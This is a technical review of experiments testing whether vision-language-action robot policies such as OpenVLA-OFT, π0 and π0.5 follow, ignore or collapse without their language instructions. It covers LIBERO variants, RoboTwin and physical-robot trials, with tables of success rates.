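Both policies follow a readable instruction almost every time. When the text is unreadable, each policy carries out one default task regardless of the instruction. For OpenVLA-OFT, that task was turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove. The policies still complete the instructed task in about a tenth of episodes, because a swapped instruction matches the default task one time in ten.

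On LIBERO-Object, when the instruction was swapped, OpenVLA-OFT completed the scene's own task in 97 to 100% of episodes and the instructed task in 0 to 1%. Both rates stayed in these ranges at every level of text corruption, including when the instruction was an intact sentence naming another object in view. When Xie and Alanwar scrambled the letters of the matching instruction, success stayed at 97 to 100%.

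The original test used a separate checkpoint for each suite, so the Object checkpoint might never have learned to use text. To rule this out, a second test used a single OpenVLA-OFT checkpoint trained on all four suites. This checkpoint completed the swapped task in 98% of episodes on Goal and 0% on Object, so it had learned to use text but did not do so on Object.

LIBERO-Spatial allows no swaps, so Xie and Alanwar only degraded the matching instruction there. With unreadable text, the Spatial checkpoint succeeded in 61 to 64% of episodes and the all-suite checkpoint in 82 to 86%. The policy either managed a given task or failed it throughout. A network that only became clumsier without readable text should fail occasionally on every task. Consistent failure on particular placements looks more like a wrong choice between the two identical bowls, although Xie and Alanwar do not report which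 bowl the arm went for.

The policy always needs its camera images to guide the arm, even when the instruction specifies the task. When Xie and Alanwar heavily blurred the images from both cameras and added noise, completion of the swapped task on Goal fell from 97% to 11% with the original sentence, and by the same proportion with the other versions of the text.

### π0.5 on the Object suite

π0.5 behaved like OpenVLA-OFT on Goal and quite differently on Object. When the instruction named a different item, it fetched that item in 28% of episodes and the scene's usual item in 30%. In the other 42% it completed neither task. The split was the same for every scene.

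When given unreadable text, the policy completed the scene's usual task 62 to 72% of the time. A valid sentence about another object kept it from that task far more often than unreadable text did, so the object's name affected its behaviour. However, the policy often failed to complete the task it was given.

Xie and Alanwar conclude that the training recipe determines whether a policy keeps using a redundant instruction. That is plausible, but their comparison cannot isolate the recipe's effect, because the two models also differ in architecture and in the data they were trained on before LIBERO. They also tried to create a redundant cue by painting a colour code for the task into the training images, but the policy never learned to use it. The 28 and 30% figures may also be specific to the public LeRobot checkpoint they tested, since Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not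 in Control*, found that π0.5 kept to the usual object much more often.

### "Do something" and a correction that should not have helped

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO. They then blanked the instructions, replaced them all with "do something", shuffled their words, or replaced each word with a mask marker at a fixed probability, and measured standard success.

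When "do something" replaced the original instructions, π0's success rate fell from 96.8% to 29.2% on Spatial, from 98.8% to 43.4% on Object, from 95.8% to 2.2% on Goal and from 85.2% to 30.2% on Long. On Object, π0 lost more than half its success without the original instructions, which OpenVLA-OFT did not need there.

Zhan and colleagues diagnose the general problem as an excess of visual influence. In their view, a policy's preferences among actions are nearly the same with and without the instruction, because the images dominate. Their remedy runs the network twice at each step, once with the instruction l and once with no text (∅), and treats the difference as the contribution of language. It then enlarges that difference by a factor γ:

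$$\tilde{s}(a)=s(a\mid v,\varnothing)+\gamma\,\big[s(a\mid v,l)-s(a\mid v,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here s is the network's score for action a, and v stands for the images. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary policy, and the main runs use γ = 1.5. The method adapts classifier-free guidance, which image generators use to make a picture match its caption more closely.

With the correction, π0's success under "do something" rose to 96.2% on Object, 79.0% on Spatial and 69.4% on Long. The instruction still named no task, so the robot must have used the images to choose the item. On Object, the layout is evidently enough to identify the task. On Goal, success rose only from 2.2% to 5.4% because its ten tasks share a layout.

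However, the formula cannot have produced the gain. With an empty instruction, the two passes through the network are identical, so the bracket is zero and the output equals that of the uncorrected policy for any γ. Yet success on Object with an empty instruction rose from 41.2 to 95.4%. Zhan and colleagues also varied γ for π0.5. Averaged over the four suites, success with an empty instruction was 50.1% for the uncorrected model and 70.0% at γ = 1.05, where the correction is almost zero. It stayed within about a point of 70.0% up to γ = 3.

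The network itself must have changed. Zhan and colleagues plot a separate training curve for the corrected version, so they apparently trained it separately. Guidance methods of this kind usually blank the text in some training examples so that the network learns to make a sensible prediction without it. If Zhan and colleagues did the same, only the corrected model was trained to act on an empty instruction. The jump from 41 to 95% would then measure the effect of that training.

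The paper warns that the corrected model may hesitate or do nothing when a command is as vague as "do something", because the correction suppresses actions that only the scene suggests. In the paper's results, however, the model carried out the scene's task more often under that command after the correction, averaging 62.5% across the suites against 26.3% before. The paper counts this as greater robustness, but it is worse for someone who wants a robot to act only on a definite request.

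### The scores side by side

In the next table, the rows for random letters or empty text come from Xie and Alanwar, the row for a random sentence comes from Jiang and colleagues, and the other rows come from Zhan and colleagues. The numbers are standard success rates in percent, except the first and third Goal entries, which give the percentage of swapped episodes in which the robot completed the instructed task.

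| Policy | Text | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one checkpoint per suite | Random letters or empty | 61–64 | 97–100 | 10–13 | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one checkpoint for all suites | Random letters or empty | 82–86 | 100 | 10 | – |
| π0.5 | Random letters or empty | 76–79 | 62–72 | 7–12 | – |
| π0.5 | Random sentence | 66.4 | 64.9 | 11.7 | 78.6 |
| π0.5 | Original | 95.4 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 89.6 |
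| π0.5 | Shuffled words | 96.4 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 90.8 |
| π0.5 | 40% of words masked | 87.2 | 90.8 | 67.6 | 85.2 |
| π0.5 | 80% of words masked | 60.0 | 63.2 | 24.6 | 74.0 |
| π0.5 | Empty | 65.0 | 51.8 | 11.4 | 72.0 |
| π0.5 | "Do something" | 47.8 | 56.2 | 10.8 | 72.8 |
| π0 | Original | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | Shuffled words | 83.0 | 97.4 | 91.6 | 85.4 |
| π0 | 40% of words masked | 15.2 | 75.0 | 33.0 | 46.8 |
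| π0 | 80% of words masked | 0.8 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| π0 | Empty | 29.8 | 41.2 | 4.6 | 25.2 |
| π0 | "Do something" | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
| π0, corrected version | Empty | 77.4 | 95.4 | 6.8 | 74.0 |
| π0, corrected version | "Do something" | 79.0 | 96.2 | 5.4 | 69.4 |

Three groups tested π0.5 with text that named no task, and it scored 7 to 12% on Goal, 52 to 72% on Object and 48 to 79% on Spatial. The Goal scores agree because Goal's shared layout limits any competent policy without task information to about 10%. The benchmark sets no such limit on the other suites, where scores depend on the checkpoint and on which meaningless text the experimenters chose. No single figure therefore describes how well π0.5 does without language. An average over suites is even less informative, since the 50.1% average for an empty instruction combines 11.4% on Goal with 72.0% on Long.

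Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in the other policies they tested. With a random sentence as the instruction, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models (robot policies also trained to predict future video) scored between 4 and 12% on Goal and between 49 and 87% on Object.

### Does unfamiliar text simply disrupt the network?

Missing information explains the losses on Goal, but not π0's drop from 98.8% to 41.2% on Object, where the layout identifies the item. One possible explanation is that the network has never encountered an empty or nonsensical instruction and produces poor actions when it gets one, regardless of the scene.

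The masking results are the best evidence that π0 fails at least partly because of the altered text itself, not only because of missing information. With 80% of the words masked, π0 did worse than with no text at all on Spatial (0.8% against 29.8%), Object (13.6% against 41.2%) and Long (11.4% against 25.2%). A sentence that keeps one word in five contains at least as much information as an empty string, so the mask markers must have caused the extra failures.

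Zhan and colleagues also trained a version of π0 on many machine-written paraphrases of each instruction, without the correction. With 80% of the words masked, this version scored 73.4% on Spatial and 69.2% on Object. Training on varied text had made the network less fragile, but it did not restore information missing from the masked instructions, such as the location of the bowl to take. The Goal score rose only from 5.4% to 12.8%.

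Jiang and colleagues tested the form of an instruction separately from its content. In one condition, they replaced only the object names with random nouns. In another, they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. On Object, π0.5 scored 96.6% with the random nouns and 64.9% with the unrelated sentence, and GR00T N1.7 scored 94.4% and 52.8%. Neither kind of text names the right item, so the policies seem to depend on the instruction reading like one from their training. The noun seems to matter little as long as it refers to nothing in the scene.

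Unfamiliar instructions don't always make a policy fail, though, and how much they disrupt it depends on the policy and the kind of text. When the words of an instruction were shuffled into a sentence absent from the training data, π0 still scored 97.4% on Object and 91.6% on Goal, but it lost nearly 14 points on Spatial. Random letters did not affect OpenVLA-OFT on Object.

The Goal scores give a rough check of whether the robot can still complete tasks. If a policy has no information about which task is wanted, its rate of completing any task in that suite is about ten times its standard success rate. π0.5 scored 11.4% with an empty instruction, which implies that it completed some task in practically every episode. The excess over 10% is within sampling error. This fits the default task that Xie and Alanwar observed directly. For π0, the estimates are about 46% with an empty instruction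 and 22% with "do something". Zhan and colleagues' rates come in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 episodes per suite, so the estimates could be off by 10 to 20 points. Even so, π0 apparently failed to finish any task in half or more of its episodes, as expected if these instructions disrupt the policy.

π0.5 is harder to explain. If an empty instruction spoiled its movements in general, it could not complete a task in nearly every Goal episode and then fail in half the Object episodes. Perhaps it had learned to find the item by its name and only partly learned to infer it from the layout, so that without the name it sometimes reached for the wrong thing. The corrected version of π0.5, which had probably practised without text, scored 99.4% on Object with an empty instruction. That result fits both explanations, since practice could have taught the network to tolerate empty text or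 to read the target from the layout. A record of which item the arm went for would help to separate them, and Zhan and colleagues scored only the right one.

### How one model can ignore language and also collapse without it

Fei and colleagues wrote that VLA models tend to ignore instructions completely, while Zhan and colleagues wrote that removing the words significantly hinders the task. The OpenVLA-OFT checkpoint trained on all four suites fits each description on a different suite. On Object, the robot fetched the usual item regardless of the instruction and succeeded every time with gibberish. On Goal, it followed swapped instructions in 98% of episodes, and its success rate fell to 10% with unreadable text. Testing only one of these suites would therefore misrepresent how much the policy depends on language.

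On Object, a network that learns only the vision-only prior has no higher training loss than one that also uses the instruction. On Goal, the network has to learn p(a|v,l) to get the actions right. It can do both because the images also indicate which kind of scene it is in.

A policy can ignore one part of an instruction and depend on another, even within one suite. On Object, π0.5 scored 96.6% with random nouns in the instruction, so it could ignore the item's name. It scored 64.9% with an unrelated sentence, so it still needed an instruction of roughly the right form. A blank test and a noun replacement test on the same model can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether it ignores language.

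Paraphrase results conflict for a similar reason. OpenVLA-OFT followed paraphrased instructions on Goal in 97% of Xie and Alanwar's episodes, but scored only 53.2% on the rewritten Goal instructions of LIBERO-Plus, which pooled three kinds of rewriting. Zhan and colleagues tested five kinds separately on Goal:

| Rewriting of the Goal instructions | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 91.4 | 95.0 |
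| Irrelevant context added | 55.8 | 93.2 |
| Objects described instead of named | 7.4 | 30.4 |
| Steps or end state spelled out | 28.4 | 90.6 |
| Other objects mentioned as distractions | 42.4 | 68.6 |

Synonyms barely reduced success, but when descriptions replaced object names, such as "the sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks" for the wine bottle, π0 succeeded no more often than a robot guessing among the ten tasks would. Such descriptions had made almost no difference to OpenVLA-OFT in the tests by Fei and colleagues, but for π0 and π0.5, on a suite where the words are needed, they reduced success more than any other kind of rewriting. Zhan and colleagues call the last two kinds of rewriting the hardest, but their own results contradict this. A policy can cope with an ordinary paraphrase by recognizing a few familiar words, so the 97% and the 53.2% need not conflict.

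A similar dependence on the instruction appears outside LIBERO when the scene does not identify the task. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, varies the objects and their positions widely between episodes. When π0.5 received instructions drawn at random from the whole benchmark, its success dropped substantially, and it succeeded only when it happened to guess the correct instruction.

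## What happens when the instruction names another object in the same scene?

In LIBERO, the robot usually fetches the object it learned to fetch in that scene, even when the instruction names a different one within reach. Xie and Alanwar found this with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, although the same model followed swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal. Fang and colleagues (February 2026) and Jiang and colleagues (October) tested swaps on more models, and also on physical robots. Their physical-robot results for π0.5 conflict. The model went for the instructed target in about two thirds of the trials in one study and about a tenth in the other.

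### Swaps in LIBERO layouts

Fang and colleagues built the LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual") benchmark by writing new instructions for LIBERO's existing layouts. Every new task is possible in its layout, but the fine-tuning data contain few or no demonstrations of it there. CF-Spatial has 15 tasks that target objects previously only in the background. CF-Object has 10 tasks that target a different item from the usual one. CF-Long has 10 multi-step tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD (for "out of distribution") has 15 tasks with objects that never appear in the fine-tuning data. No suite uses the LIBERO-Goal layout, where a policy has to use the text.

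The researchers ran the official LIBERO checkpoints of OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 for 50 trials per task. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of trials in which the robot touched the named object or completed the instructed task. The second is the percentage in which it touched the object or completed the task that went with the layout in training.

| Policy and measure | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD |
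|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, touched | 6.8 / 84.7 | 2.0 / 99.6 | 4.0 / 62.9 | 6.0 / 87.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, completed | 1.1 / 80.7 | 0.0 / 97.6 | 0.2 / 54.4 | 0.1 / 81.7 |
| π0, touched | 70.9 / 37.1 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 18.0 / 72.4 |
| π0, completed | 34.4 / 19.1 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 1.1 / 63.1 | 2.7 / 52.9 |
| π0.5, touched | 39.3 / 61.3 | 11.4 / 68.8 | 51.6 / 58.4 | 20.7 / 74.0 |
| π0.5, completed | 24.4 / 56.9 | 5.8 / 66.8 | 15.8 / 50.4 | 6.9 / 69.6 |

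Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0.4% of trials and the scene's original task in 78.6%. π0.5 completed the instructed task most often of the three policies, in 13.2% of trials, but still completed the original task in 60.9%.

On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials and finished the task in 34.4%, so about half of the trials where the arm reached the right object failed later, in the grasp or the placement. On CF-Object, the arm seldom reached the named object, so poor grasping or placement can't explain the low completion rates there.

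Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned and tested X-VLA, a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters, and describe its failures as similar to those of the other models. This is true of three suites. On CF-Object, for example, X-VLA never completed the instructed task and completed the usual one in 50.2% of trials. But on CF-Long, it completed the instructed task in 47.6% of trials and the usual one in 9.1%. The researchers don't explain this exception, but it shows that the same model can ignore a swap in one suite and often follow it in another.

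Jiang and colleagues concentrated on LIBERO-Object. Each of its ten layouts contains the usual item and five others, and they changed only the item's name in the instruction "pick up the … and place it in the basket". All the named items appear in the training data. Their looser measure counts a trial as soon as the arm commits to approaching an object. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. FastWAM learns to predict video during training but skips the prediction when it controls the robot. LingBot-VA learns to predict future frames and actions together. The table gives percentages of trials.

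| Policy on LIBERO-Object | Approached named item | Approached usual item | Completed named task | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |

Learning to predict video did not help, and there is little reason to expect it to. If a layout always ends with the ketchup in the basket, the best video prediction for that layout ends the same way.

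The almost even split that Xie and Alanwar found for π0.5 on this suite is therefore probably specific to their LeRobot checkpoint. Fang and colleagues used Physical Intelligence's released weights and found 5.8% for the named item and 66.8% for the usual one. Jiang and colleagues worked from the company's code and found 11.5% and 69.5%.

### How strongly the scene favours its usual object

Comparing three kinds of text in the same suite shows how much the scene contributes. The next table gives Fang and colleagues' results on LIBERO-Object, as the percentage of trials in which each policy completed the scene's own task. The last column comes from CF-Object.

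| Policy | Matching instruction | No language | Instruction for another item |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4 | 98.2 | 97.6 |
| π0 | 98.8 | 26.8 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 56.6 | 66.8 |

The text made less than one point of difference for OpenVLA-OFT. π0 and π0.5 completed the scene's original task more often when the instruction asked for something else than when they received no text. These two models seem to need a sentence in a familiar form to work well, but to take the target from the layout. Without language, π0's average success rate over the four ordinary LIBERO suites fell from 94.2% to 18.5%, which contradicts Fang and colleagues' claim that all three models retain high performance.

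A plot of 50 trials on pick-and-place tasks from CF-Spatial shows where π0.5 closed its gripper. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly on the usual object. With an instruction for another object, they spread over both objects. With an empty instruction, most landed on the usual object again, so in these scenes π0.5 defaults to the task it was trained on there.

A robot might also fail a swapped task because it never learned the necessary movement. To check this, the researchers removed the usual object from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4% and π0's from 34.4% to 51.1%, so both had learned the movements for many of the tasks they had failed, and the usual object had been drawing the arm away. OpenVLA-OFT improved from 1.1% to 14.4%, but it touched the named object in only 31.9% of trials even with the usual object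 gone.

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the guidance method of Zhan and colleagues, but it works on finished movements. At each step it computes one action chunk with the instruction and another from a network trained without text, then exaggerates the difference between them, which reduces the scene's influence. For π0.5 this raised completion of the instructed task from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered completion of the usual task from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the robot still did the usual task more often than the requested one.

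A related experiment suggests that training a policy to tolerate missing text can make it worse at following instructions. Fine-tuning π0.5 with randomly blanked instructions lowered its success on the instructed CF-Spatial tasks from 24.4% to 3.7% and raised the share of trials in which it completed the usual task from 56.9% to 86.5%. Zhan and colleagues' corrected model probably also learned from blanked text, and it scored very well on empty instructions. A policy can become robust to empty instructions by relying more on the scene.

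### Instructions that the scene cannot satisfy

A valid swap has a correct answer. The ketchup is on the table, the robot can reach it, and an evaluator can see whether the arm goes there. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, tested the opposite case, in which no action in the scene would satisfy the instruction. Their benchmark, ICBench, keeps LIBERO's scenes and alters a few words of the instruction in one of four ways:

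- a wrong attribute for the object to be moved, such as "white bowl" when the only bowls are black
- a wrong attribute for the destination, such as "black plate"
- both at once
- a spatial relation that can't hold, such as putting the wine bottle under the cabinet instead of on it.

They ran 50 trials of each altered task on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, and the simulator checked whether the robot met the original goal. A high score in the last four columns therefore means the robot did the original task anyway.

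| Suite and policy | Original | Object attribute | Destination attribute | Both | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, π0 | 96.8 | 90.4 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 92.4 |
| Spatial, π0.5 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 97.6 |
| Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 92.4 |
| Object, π0 | 98.8 | 93.8 | 90.2 | 98.2 | 91.6 |
| Object, π0.5 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 90.4 | 96.4 | 88.2 |
| Object, OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
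| Goal, π0 | 95.8 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| Goal, π0.5 | 97.6 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| Goal, OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 90.2 |

In 31 of the 36 altered conditions, success stayed at 90% or more. Zhang and colleagues call this "linguistic blindness" and conclude that images dominate the choice of action, but the Goal results don't support that description. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.8% on Goal with a wrong attribute, far above the 10% or so possible without the text, so it must have identified the task from the rest of the sentence. The policies ignored an adjective or a preposition, which is a much narrower failure than ignoring the whole instruction. On Object the high scores add little to the blank test, because OpenVLA-OFT completes those tasks without any text.

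Whether the robot should have failed is also debatable. If there is only one bowl and it is black, a helpful person might treat "white" as a slip and pick up the bowl, or might ask. The policy can't ask, and LIBERO's demonstrations contain no example of declining a task. An altered spatial relation is a stricter test, because someone who asked for the bottle under the cabinet would not accept it on top. This change also produced the largest drop in the table, from 95.8% to 76.4% for π0 on Goal. A valid swap avoids these problems because the right response is an ordinary movement to an object in view.

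Zhang and colleagues also tested π0 on a physical Franka arm. The instruction was to place a blue cube in an open drawer, and the altered versions included an attribute that no object had or a relation that could not hold. They report that the arm frequently put the cube in the drawer anyway, but give no trial counts. When they applied their own remedy, which shifts the network's attention towards the words of the instruction at run time, the arm hovered or closed its gripper on nothing. They interpret this as detecting the contradiction. Hovering might be a sensible response to an impossible request, but closing the gripper on nothing is more likely a malfunction.

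### Random nouns and unrelated sentences

Jiang and colleagues tested their random-noun and random-sentence instructions on all four LIBERO suites and on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 100 attempts per task. RoboTwin's clean setting keeps the nominal scene, and its randomized setting varies textures, clutter, lighting, table height and camera position. Each cell gives the success rate in percent with the original instruction, then with random nouns, then with a random sentence. Success means completing the scene's own task.

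| Benchmark | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2 | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4 | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6 | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6 | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8 |
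| RoboTwin, clean | 72.8 / 60.3 / 48.9 | 69.5 / 58.2 / 48.4 | 91.9 / 81.6 / 51.0 | 92.9 / 82.6 / 59.6 |
| RoboTwin, randomized | 71.3 / 56.1 / 47.0 | 67.4 / 48.9 / 42.1 | 91.8 / 76.6 / 38.8 | 91.6 / 76.4 / 48.6 |

Of the two world-action models, a random sentence hurt FastWAM more on Spatial (a loss of about 61 points, against 13 on Object) and LingBot-VA more on Object (about 50 points, against 23 on Spatial). Both models had the same scenes, so the difference must come from the models.

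The random-noun scores on LIBERO are weak evidence that the policies can do without the object's name, because the test replaced only words on a list of 45 object names. That list includes "basket", "bowl" and "plate" but not "ketchup", "milk", "soup", "juice" or "stove". "Pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" therefore lost only the word "basket", and at least eight of the ten LIBERO-Object instructions kept a word that identifies the target, so π0.5's score of 96.6% there is not good evidence that it can ignore the item's name. The same gap in the list explains how π0.5 could reach 81.5% on LIBERO-Goal, where it needs the text, since instructions such as "Turn on the stove" were left unchanged.

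RoboTwin provides a better test because Jiang and colleagues replaced every object expression in its instructions, including multi-word descriptions. Random nouns lowered success by 10 to 19 points, and the policies kept more than 70% of their original success in every case. With an unrelated sentence, they kept between 42% and 70%. The policies can evidently tell what to do from many RoboTwin scenes alone, as they can from most LIBERO scenes. The researchers did not test valid swaps on RoboTwin, so the policies might still follow a sensible request for another object.

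### Physical robots

For the real-world swaps, Jiang and colleagues arranged the same six objects in six layouts and used the same basket instruction as in LIBERO-Object. π0.5 approached the usual object in 80.8% of trials and the named one in 10.8%. GR00T N1.7 approached the usual object in 94.2% and the named one in 4.2%. π0.5 completed the named task in 5.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 3.3%. These percentages are consistent with 120 trials per model. Taken alone, this experiment suggests that the LIBERO-Object result holds almost unchanged on physical robots.

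Fang and colleagues got different results with π0.5 on a Franka arm. They started from a version already trained on DROID, a large dataset recorded with the same kind of robot setup. Each of their scenes allows three tasks. They recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of the other two, except in the scene with a Rubik's Cube and a basketball, where they recorded none of the other two. They ran 10 trials per instruction and moved the objects between trials. For each scene, the table combines the 20 trials of the two instructions with one demonstration or none, and groups them by what the robot attempted.

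| Scene (the practised task comes first) | Instructed task | Practised task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Coke / Sprite / Fanta | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Pick up the tape / mustard / Pringles | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up the middle / left / right cup | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Pick up the corn can on the table / on the plate / in the bowl | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Stack the cup / put it on the plate / in the basket | 17 | 1 | 2 |
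| Pick up the cup / Rubik's Cube / basketball | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Move a cup, then pour Coke / Sprite / Fanta | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Apple then banana / banana then apple / apple only | 8 | 12 | 0 |

In the six scenes with short tasks, π0.5 attempted the instructed task in 81 of 120 trials. It distinguished three drinks cans of the same shape almost perfectly, and it usually went for the cube or the basketball although it had seen no demonstrations of either. It fell back on the practised task when three identical cups differed only in position. When told to move only the apple, it put both fruits on the tray in 8 of 10 trials. With the corn cans, every wrong choice was the other little-practised can, so those errors did not come from falling back on a default task.

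Success rates were lower than these counts suggest, because the robot often chose the right object but then dropped or missed it. A few extra demonstrations helped with the left cup, the right cup, the plate and the basket. π0.5 completed 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 with one each and 22 with two each.

The two physical experiments differ in several ways, and no one has varied them separately. Jiang and colleagues' six scenes differ only in how the objects are arranged, so a policy can learn to read the target from the arrangement. Fang and colleagues moved the objects between trials, which makes the arrangement a poor guide to the target. Their model followed instructions worst in the scene where the targets differed only in position. It had also seen a demonstration of most of the alternatives, though the cube and the basketball show that this wasn't essential.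 A fixed arrangement, rather than the simulator, is the most likely cause of the strong pull towards the usual object.

In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, which introduced OpenVLA-OFT, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) describe a failure that a fixed pairing of scene and task can't explain. They trained the model on a two-armed ALOHA robot for two tasks in which the instruction named one of three targets. In one, the robot had to scoop raisins, pretzels or a mix of almonds and green M&Ms into a bowl. In the other, it had to put a green pepper, a red pepper or an ear of corn into a pot. Each ingredient had 15 demonstrations and each vegetable had 100. The plain model approached the named target in 33% of trials on both tasks, the rate expected from picking among three targets at random.

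Kim and colleagues recorded 300 demonstrations of the pot task, partly in the hope that a larger set would improve language following, but it wasn't enough. They blame misleading cues in the images, especially from the wrist cameras, and note that the instruction may matter only at one moment, such as just after the robot picks up the spoon. In most frames of a demonstration, the arm is already moving toward the pepper or the corn, so the images alone predict the next movement well.

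Their solution was feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, which brings the instruction into the image processing itself. The network averages the vectors for the words of the instruction and computes from them a scale γ and a shift β for each image feature. It then changes the features F of every image patch in the same way:

$$\hat{F}=(1+\gamma)\odot F+\beta$$

With FiLM, which gives each feature its own multiplier, OpenVLA-OFT followed the named target more reliably than any other policy compared. Without FiLM, its performance fell to chance on both tasks, a drop too large to dismiss even though the tests had only 12 and 24 trials. π0 and another large model, RDT-1B, also followed the named target more often than policies trained from scratch.

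Kim and colleagues left FiLM out of their LIBERO models because the policies without it "already demonstrate good language grounding". They judged this by ordinary success rates, but the released LIBERO checkpoint never completed an instructed task on CF-Object. FiLM raised LIBERO success only slightly, as one would expect from a benchmark where most scenes reveal the task without the instruction.

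The failure isn't universal outside LIBERO, either. Kim and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT without FiLM on BridgeData V2, which contains 50,365 real single-arm demonstrations. They found that it followed language satisfactorily and suggest that it inherited this ability from OpenVLA, which had already been trained on the same data. Its success rate across tasks that included tests of language was 69.2%, against 65.8% for OpenVLA, but they did not record how often a wrong choice was the usual one for that scene. On real robots, results range from near-total failure to mostly correct choices, but they come from few trials and only a handful of models. None of these studies tested π0.7, the successor that Physical Intelligence presented in 2026 as "steerable".

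## What does the robot do when the instruction contains no task?

When the instruction names no task, the robot moves anyway and often completes a task that nobody requested. The swapped instructions always gave the robot a possible task, so they couldn't show whether it would hold still when it should. Jang and colleagues (October 2026) focused on that question and tested six checkpoints on LIBERO-Goal, with 200 episodes of up to 300 steps in each condition.

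Two of the checkpoints are versions of GR00T N1.7, one released by NVIDIA and one that the researchers fine-tuned. The others are π0.5, FastWAM and two small open policies, SmolVLA and Evo-1.

### Movement without an instruction

With a blank instruction, none of the six checkpoints held still in any of its 200 episodes, even though Jang and colleagues counted arm drift of up to 5 centimetres as holding still. Each checkpoint's gripper touched an object or fixture in at least 98% of episodes.

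The table gives percentages of episodes. The first two columns of numbers show success on the scene's own task, and the last three show any-task completion.

| Checkpoint | Own task, original instruction | Own task, blank | Any task, blank | Any task, "do something" | Any task, "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's | 96.0 | 3.0 | 43.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, researchers' | 92.5 | 6.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
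| π0.5 | 96.0 | 9.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 86.5 |
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 2.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 5.0 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Five of the six checkpoints completed some task in 30.5 to 94.0% of the episodes with a blank instruction, but they succeeded at the scene's own task in only 2.5 to 9.0%. The instructions "Do something" and "xxx" gave similar results, and no checkpoint held still under either.

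SmolVLA completed almost no tasks but still moved the arm. Under a blank instruction, its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes and turned it on in five. Under "do something", it touched nothing in 153 episodes, but the arm moved in all of them, typically by 42 centimetres at its furthest point. SmolVLA was also the weakest policy with ordinary instructions, so its low completion rate could reflect poor manipulation skill as well as the missing text.

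FastWAM's behavior is harder to explain. It touched the bowl first in 186 of the 200 blank episodes but completed only 61 tasks, although it succeeds 95.5% of the time with an instruction. The bowl has four possible destinations in LIBERO-Goal, and the policy computes new movements every eight steps. Without an instruction to specify the destination, it may switch between them after the grasp. Jang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

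### Which task the robot falls back on

Each checkpoint tends towards one or two tasks, and these differ between checkpoints even though the scenes are identical. The next table shows the task each checkpoint completed most often under a blank instruction.

| Checkpoint | LIBERO suites used for fine-tuning | Most frequent task | Share of completed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's | Goal | Bowl on top of the cabinet | 45 of 87 |
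| GR00T N1.7, researchers' | Long, then Goal | Wine bottle on the rack | 52 of 126 |
| π0.5 | All four | Bowl on the plate | 119 of 188 |
| FastWAM | Probably all four | Bowl on the plate | 53 of 61 |
| Evo-1 | All four | Bowl on the plate | 70 of 113 |
| SmolVLA | Not documented | Turn on the stove | 5 of 5 |

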